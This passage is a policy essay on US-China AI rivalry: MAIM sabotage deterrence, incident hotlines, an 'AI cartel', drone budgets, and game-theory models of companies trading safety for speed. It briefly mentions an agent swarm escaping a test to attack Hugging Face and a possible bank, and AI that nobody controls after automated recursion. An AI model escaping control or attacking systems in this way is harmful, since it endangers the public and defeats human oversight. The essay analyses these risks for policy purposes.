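The best-known proposal based on threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

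Suppose that an American company is about to let thousands of AI systems take over its research and design their own successors, a process Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". If the project works, the United States might gain weapons that China can't counter. If it goes wrong, it might produce AI that nobody controls. China has reason to fear both outcomes and can't rely on American promises about either. But its spies could secretly corrupt the training run, its hackers could attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort its forces could fire missiles. American leaders can foresee this, so they have less reason to start the project, and Chinese leaders have less reason to start their own because the United States could respond in the same way.

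MAIM therefore depends on striking first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

### What the threat needs

A state can't sabotage a project that it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing scheme and mistake it for a superintelligence project, prompting an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because a better algorithm doesn't show up in satellite photographs. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Another drawback of spying is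 that agents who monitor a rival's progress can bring home its methods and speed up their own side's work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but a false alarm does more harm when a government has prepared to attack in response. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a working threat to get the inspections.

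For deterrence to work, the projects must also be vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and replacement chips depend on a fragile supply chain. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, because he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that developers could restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the two sides kept sabotaging each other and neither stopped.

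Slowing a project down through sabotage may not deter a state from starting it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. To see when this holds, suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and a failed bid leaves it with nothing. If holding back also leaves it with nothing, any chance of success is worth taking. But if holding back leaves it with an ordinary AI industry worth 20, it should try only if its chance of success is better than one in five. The threat of sabotage therefore works better if it covers a narrow activity and leaves the rest of AI alone. This is partly why Hendrycks and Khoja tie it to especially risky methods, above all recursion.

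Both sides would then have to recognise recursion. Anthropic's 14-day bar on using a new model to build its successors implies that AI systems routinely help after that, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when help became full automation. Abecassis expects developers to approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and fears that rivals would have little time to respond once somebody crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague, since American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing, whereas a blackout would be obvious.

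Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. MAIM would then look a lot like MIRI's treaty, but it would rely on threats instead of a signed agreement.

The last requirement is that the fighting stays limited. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder, in which states start with small, covert sabotage and attack openly only if the rival persists. The early steps would warn the rival while it could still back down. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that neither side in the Cold War could win by striking first, whereas under MAIM striking first is the whole policy. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frightened states would attack anyway, and that agreed steps would at least make the attacks easier to interpret.

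It is doubtful that states would attack anyway. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that one of the theory's premises is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. A small, steady American lead would not have that effect. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might even be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If Mazarr and Mueller are right, announcing a policy of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

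Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its data centres and the rest of society against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. But Mazarr's protections include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make a nervous rival more suspicious. They also conflict with MAIM, which depends on those facilities staying exposed. Mueller observes that a country can't make its AI as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rival by leaving that AI vulnerable.

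### How confidence-building works

Confidence-building measures address the mistakes that worry Arnold. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests using them for now, because it may be too early for AI arms control while governments are still working out what they want from the technology.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for confidence-building. It barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other and required notice of dangerous exercises, but did not reduce either fleet. Its rules were written for ships commanded by human captains.

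Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies are heading toward each other at night, each doing 20 knots. At four nautical miles apart, they are six minutes from colliding. Both would normally turn right, but the first boat's software misidentifies the other as a fishing vessel and turns left across its path. To the second boat's supervisor on shore, this looks like an attempt to ram. The supervisor radios the first boat, but nobody answers because nobody is aboard. The supervisor might reasonably conclude that the silence is deliberate and order the second boat to fire.

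Suppose that both navies mark uncrewed boats with an agreed light and radio signal. The supervisor then knows that the other boat has no crew, so its silence means little and a strange turn may be a software fault. The signal also identifies a control room to call. If the other navy had given notice of a test in those waters, the supervisor might have kept clear. Shared definitions matter too, because the signal would mislead if one navy used it for boats that steer themselves and the other for boats with a remote pilot. After a collision, the navies could exchange the boats' records and correct the fault before it caused another.

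These measures would not prevent a deliberate attack, and a navy could falsely mark a boat carrying commandos as uncrewed. Marking a boat as uncrewed may also tempt a rival to seize it, since there would be no crew to hurt. China took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it within days.

### Declarations and summits

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for countries to put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also defines AI and autonomy, so countries at least have shared terms for discussing them. But it is not binding, it provides for no inspections, and neither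 China nor Russia has endorsed it.

A series of summits on responsible military AI has had more trouble keeping the support of the great powers. China and the United States both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China both declined to sign.

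### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed, but Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that such talks would also show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. This would help Washington, which can't otherwise tell a cloud-computing project from a superintelligence project, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

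On 20 September Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held this first round of AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade talks give the two countries a regular occasion to discuss AI, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue. Trump and Xi approved the alert channel in Washington later that month. In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

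The attack on Hugging Face shows why such a channel could matter. If a similar swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it. Washington could use the channel to explain that the swarm had escaped from a test and how to block it. This would work only if the company running the test noticed the escape and told the government promptly, the government admitted an embarrassing failure, and Beijing believed the explanation. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The agreement that Bessent described in Shenzhen was about a separate matter, human control of military AI.

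### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, propose something between confidence-building and a treaty in their chapter of the Perry World House collection. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine them closely to tell them apart. But both are so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that doing so would reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors who studied a general AI model's training data and algorithms might learn a great deal about its owner's industry and weapons, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

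They would therefore stop trying to limit AI itself and instead make its military uses easier to recognise. Governments have done this before without intending to. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets remained above ground, so the two were hard to confuse.

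Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and AI companies to create such differences on purpose, through an "AI cartel". Members would put verifiable digital marks on military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and audit one another. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

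An army that wanted to hide a system would leave the mark off, and finding unmarked systems would require the intrusive inspections that the cartel is meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe's best answer is that cheating becomes harder once a country has accepted rules, as Iran found when its earlier agreement to safeguards made its nuclear work more difficult to conceal. They also admit that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage and if reaching AGI first did not let one country eliminate its adversaries. MAIM rests on nearly the opposite assumptions, so a government's choice between the two plans depends largely on how much it expects the first country to reach AGI to gain.

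### Does this leave the race running?

People who want a cap on AI object that hotlines and digital marks would make the race more orderly without slowing it. Trump approved the alert channel while refusing to slow AI development. If the main danger is that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, a warning may arrive too late to help. A government could also use its dialogue with a rival as an excuse for doing nothing more.

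Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary rivals won't accept a halt until they can detect and stop violations, and that transparency and the threat of sabotage would let them do both. The same argument applies to gentler measures, since countries that already share an incident channel and a set of tests would have less to set up if they later decided to limit AI. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, so a country has to start reassuring its rival before a crisis.

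The Cold War gives this reply some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic weapons. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that may explain the treaty better than the hotline does. The Soviet nuclear arsenal also kept growing until the mid-1980s. And nine years would be far too long to wait if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could threaten the whole internet within months.

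## Is there a race, and who is driving it?

Most of the plans described so far assume that the United States and China are racing. If they aren't, a crash programme to win could start a race, and a treaty might be easier to get than its supporters fear. Whether there is a race depends partly on which one people mean, because armies buying drones, companies training models and governments hoping for superintelligence don't all behave alike.

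### Applying the definition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that there was no AI arms race. In Scharre's view, AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Countries may well be in a technology race to adopt it, and the largest long-term gains may come from civilian uses.

Scharre also tested whether military spending fit the definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries must be raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. They must be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies, and competition between them, rather than domestic politics, must be causing the increase. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at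 more than 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met every condition except the one on spending growth. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

The totals still fall short of Wallace's threshold. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that China's spending rose by 7.4% in 2025 and Russia's by 5.9%, while American spending fell by 7.5%. The American figure is a little misleading, because the fall came mainly from reduced military aid to other countries, especially Ukraine. China's rise was its largest in a decade, but over the nine years from 2016 its spending grew by an average of about 5.5% a year, only just above Wallace's normal range. Growth above 10% was more common among the neighbours of Russia and China, with Poland's spending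 rising by 23% and Taiwan's by 14%.

### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested far more money for drones. The request would increase funding by 24,000% for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. Critics often apply that percentage to autonomous weapons as a whole, for which they say the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones the previous year, mostly outside that office. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

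Budget analyst Todd Harrison says the Pentagon also planned to spread the $53.6 billion over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on which figures are compared. The last row below assumes equal yearly shares, and the categories may not match exactly from year to year.

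| What is compared | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autonomous warfare office alone | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | About 240-fold |
| All drones and defences against them | $16.5 billion | $74.2 billion | 4.5-fold |
| The same, with the $53.6 billion spread over five years | $16.5 billion | $31.3 billion | 1.9-fold |

Much of the money would not buy weapons. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for the software and testing that would let the machines work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training. Many of the drones could have remote pilots rather than operate autonomously. The overview also includes a $46 billion request for AI computing infrastructure,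 which is a better sign of interest in AI itself. Adding the drone software and two smaller AI items brings the AI total to $53.4 billion. That is only 3.7% of the $1.45 trillion request, but about five times AI's share in 2020.

Congress seems unlikely to provide most of it. The administration put the drone money in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that in October Hegseth was still promoting the request as a one-time investment that would take the Pentagon from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since acknowledged that the bill probably won't pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*, though he hopes to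 find the money in other ways.

The regular spending bills provide much less. The Senate's version contains $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare office, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. The House Appropriations Committee offers the office $1 billion, which would still be more than four times what it received the year before.

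By Wallace's definition, there is no arms race in 2026. The full American request would have raised the defence budget by about 42%, but the definition concerns actual spending by two countries. Scharre's opinion doesn't seem to have changed much. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and called the contest with China an "adoption competition".

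### An arms race too cheap to show up

Wallace's test suits battleships and nuclear missiles, which are expensive enough to noticeably change a national budget, but not small drones. One Pentagon programme set aside $1 billion to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, or roughly $3,000 each. At that price, an army could multiply its drone fleet a hundredfold for about a thousandth of what the United States spends on its military in a year. Software that a company has already developed for civilian customers is also too cheap to noticeably change a national budget. A broader definition like Tulliu and Schmalberger's, which is based on whether rivals arm in response to each other, would cover more cases.

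There is some evidence of this kind of response. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Pentagon officials had concluded that America's combat drone programme lagged behind China's and that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. The officials pressed American companies to catch up. Three months ahead of schedule, Anduril then began making self-flying drones in Ohio that looked similar to ones China had displayed, according to Times passages quoted by Common Dreams. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if Congress refused the extra money. If that happened, the drone build-up could speed up while total spending stayed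 flat.

But part of the build-up is a response to the war in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the request, said the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Any army watching that war would want more drones, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's army published in 2023 and 2024, and found the army seeking AI in every domain of war. The uses listed by The Decoder include uncrewed combat vehicles, tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and defending computer networks. The requests are good evidence of what officers want but weaker evidence of what works, since an army can ask for a drone swarm years before anybody delivers one. They also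 don't show how much China spends on military AI in total.

Even less is known about Russia. SIPRI says that Russia has moved towards buying large numbers of cheaper weapons as the war in Ukraine has continued, and that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Cheap drones don't necessarily use AI, however, and about 79% of Russia's national defence budget for 2025 was classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the budget went on AI.

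Scharre prefers to call this a security dilemma, which can arise at any rate of spending. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. Scharre worries that AI could change war in a similar way even if it never takes up much of any country's budget.

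### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for a crash programme to build superintelligence depends on the claim that China is trying to build it first. China's official plans offer only limited support for this. The targets in the State Council's 2017 plan were mostly industrial, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was about adoption, with a goal of more than 70% of the country using new AI devices and agents by 2027. But China could pursue superintelligence alongside these goals, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan.

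Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also described general intelligence as the company's aim. Executives in California say similar things, and executives in both countries have an incentive to impress investors and recruits.

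Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, are developing the country's most capable models. China's army then uses those models. This counts against the idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it doesn't make the models harmless, because the army benefits from progress it didn't fund. The Observatory argues that restricting chips would therefore slow the army as well as the laboratories. The army's procurement documents also show that it has tried to buy American chips directly. A Reuters review published by BusinessWorld found that military affiliates have sought and used Huawei's chips as well.

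Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

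Both can be right, because the size of one building doesn't determine the quality of a country's models. A laboratory can spread its work over several smaller sites, rent computers abroad or learn from a competitor's answers. Raschka's figure also leaves out the stronger models that the leading American laboratories have not released, and good benchmark scores don't show that a company could serve as many customers as its rivals. Compute matters more to the argument about superintelligence. If reaching superintelligence requires running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers at once, a country with far fewer chips will struggle to get there first, even if its chatbots are nearly as good.

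The shortage also makes China's intentions harder to judge. A government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips would probably still promote adoption, because that would be the best use of the chips it had. Much of the evidence for an adoption strategy is therefore also consistent with China wanting to race to the frontier but lacking the chips. How China used a large new supply of chips would be better evidence. Giving most of them to one or two laboratories for giant training runs would greatly strengthen the case that there is a race, and giving them to hospitals, factories and ministries would greatly strengthen the case against it.

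### Do people who talk about a race create it?

A race can begin because people believe there is one. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side holds back only if it thinks the other probably will too. A politician who convinces the public that China will never stop makes restraint look foolish, even if China would have stopped.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, studies how the idea of a race is used as an argument against regulation. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules in the hope of getting ahead. The evidence is largely statements by officials and companies. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. Supporters of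 a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed that May but Congress did not enact, warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

Lawfare quotes Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as full of industry insiders, some of whom worked for the companies that would win the contracts.

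Abiri leaves open whether the race is real, but argues that deregulation fails even if it is, because it assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. Against the first assumption, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This weakens the case that coming first brings a permanent advantage, though it would matter less if even a brief lead could grow on its own, as Aschenbrenner expects.

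Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, attacks the idea of a race more directly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which contrasts the rhetoric of a race to superintelligence with the reality. If he is right that the idea is largely an American invention, AI would fail Wallace's test for a second reason, because Wallace excluded build-ups caused by domestic forces.

A claim isn't false just because companies benefit from it. China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, four years before Schmidt's commission reported, so Washington didn't invent China's ambition. Amodei is also a difficult case for the theory, because he invokes China as often as anyone yet wants to slow his own industry. Google and OpenAI declared their "code reds" in response to each other. If politicians stopped mentioning China and these companies kept up their pace, that would be good evidence that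 talk about China wasn't driving them.

Congress's response to Hegseth's drone program also suggests that race rhetoric doesn't control policy. Rather than rush to fund the drones, House appropriators called the administration's funding plan "risky and uncoordinated". So far the rhetoric seems to have been more effective at preventing regulation, which costs the government nothing, than at raising money. It may not deserve all the credit for that either, since companies had commercial reasons to oppose rules long before anyone worried about China.

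### What armies and companies want from each other

AI companies used to keep more distance from the military. OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that wording. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It abandoned the pledge in February 2025, with executives partly citing global competition for AI leadership. That summer the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

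The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure it can put on an AI company. In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately.

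Anthropic was an unlikely target, since few companies argue harder that the United States must stay ahead of China. But agreeing that a country should lead doesn't settle who decides how its military uses the technology. The episode also looks much like the prisoner's dilemma between companies. If only one developer refuses a military use, it may lose the customer without preventing the use, because a competitor can accept. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, buy a worse model or build its own.

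Companies also influence the army, because they decide which capabilities it can buy, and the Pentagon needs them more than it needed most suppliers in the past. China's army is in a similar position. State-owned companies still lead its AI procurement, but CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and colleagues work, found that newer private suppliers and research institutions with no well-known defence links also play a substantial part.

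### Where the money comes from

The military contracts are small by the industry's standards. A $200 million contract is one five-hundredth of the $100 billion that OpenAI hoped to raise at the end of 2025. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast at least $175 billion. Some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. But the two companies' planned spending, which didn't need approval from Congress, came to about eight times the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure.

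CEPA, a Washington research institute, concludes that profit drives AI innovation and that the leading companies are not mainly building weapons. It suggests judging them by revenue and market share, and warns that selective statistics can support almost any claim about who is winning. For frontier models, the spending figures support its view fairly strongly. Companies would still be racing to sell chatbots and coding agents even if militaries lost interest in AI.

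Drones are different because armies are the main customers for combat drones and can create a market by ordering them. Governments also affect frontier AI through chip export controls, data centre permits and decisions not to regulate, none of which appear in their budgets. The Pentagon could put Anthropic's business at risk in a dispute over a contract that was tiny compared with the company's other income. Even so, an agreement that covered only military programmes would not cover the laboratories that make the most capable AI models, or most of the money that funds them.

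## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

Rivalry between AI companies endangers other people mainly if the companies give up safety to stay ahead. They could spend less on testing and security, or develop AI so quickly that safety research can't keep up. The case for one country stopping alone depends partly on how much safety companies give up because of competition, as the earlier payoff example showed. Theorists have shown how competition could make developers less careful, but there is much less evidence that it does so in real companies.

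### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

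Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader chooses a safety of *s*. To overtake, the second team has to set its own safety just below *s* minus the leader's lead, and that is also roughly its chance of a safe success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team values that outcome at 1 − *e*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

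*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

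The second team never overtakes the leader in this model. The leader cuts its precautions only to deter the second team from trying, so a race can be dangerous even when the winner is certain from the start.

A longer lead makes the leader safer, which supports Anthropic's argument for staying well ahead of China. But a hostile rival may take risks to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it may gamble on the technology before it understands it, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from gambling, so it waits. A moderate lead over a hostile rival can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. Nobody knows whether the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic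 wants would count as moderate.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The table below gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, if a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
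|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, two bitter rivals who don't know where they stand take every precaution. If one of them cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about five percentage points. But it would also add a 10% chance of disaster to the half of races it was already going to win, so it would lose about as much as it gained. Once both teams know where they stand, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its safety sharply. A leader that is far ahead can still take every precaution, but that is no safer than when neither team knew its position, so it doesn't make up for the added risk in close races.

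This result complicates proposals for companies to admit outside evaluators or for governments to exchange test results, because both could reveal how close the rivals are. However, the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't see a rival speed up and respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. While the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the AI gets further above it. The firms care only about profit, yet they sometimes hold back. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is not stable, meaning that a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival kept going. In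 between, both racing and restraint are stable, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other, as in a stag hunt.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product has more to gain by breaking an understanding to hold back, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Whether openness helps depends largely on what companies can do with the information. Companies that learn only that the race is close may cut corners out of fear. But openness gives both companies a reason to hold back if each can see that the other has slowed down, and can speed up again if the other stops cooperating.

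Safety research can also fail to reduce the danger. Suppose a state would deploy a new military system if the chance of disaster were 15%, but wait if it were 25%. Research that lowers the chance from 25% to 15% leads the state to deploy the system, so the actual risk rises from almost nothing to 15%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is a problem when states are holding back because the technology is too dangerous. If they would deploy it anyway, making it safer lowers the risk.

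This matters for the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that rivals share safety research, since the research could encourage a state to act sooner. But Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress on safety favours restraint, because a firm that pauses doesn't have to wait as long for the threshold to catch up. They disagree because the states that Stafford and colleagues worry about are already waiting at the start, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms may be racing.

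### More companies and less time

Adding competitors usually increases the risk in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

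That could help explain why some executives warn of disaster while building the technology. But an executive who thinks their own company is unusually careful would do the same, so the behavior can also be explained without game theory.

These results strengthen the earlier worry that breaking AI monopolies could intensify the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes a way to avoid this. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would choose together. But companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

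Gan's model is mainly about speed. Three laboratories each choose how much compute to use for making AI more capable, while the share they use for safety stays fixed. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A shared rule on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the audits in the White House accord to slow the race.

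None of these figures is a forecast. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the competition to produce that share. The model can show how much competition would be needed to explain that speed, but not that competition is the real reason companies move fast.

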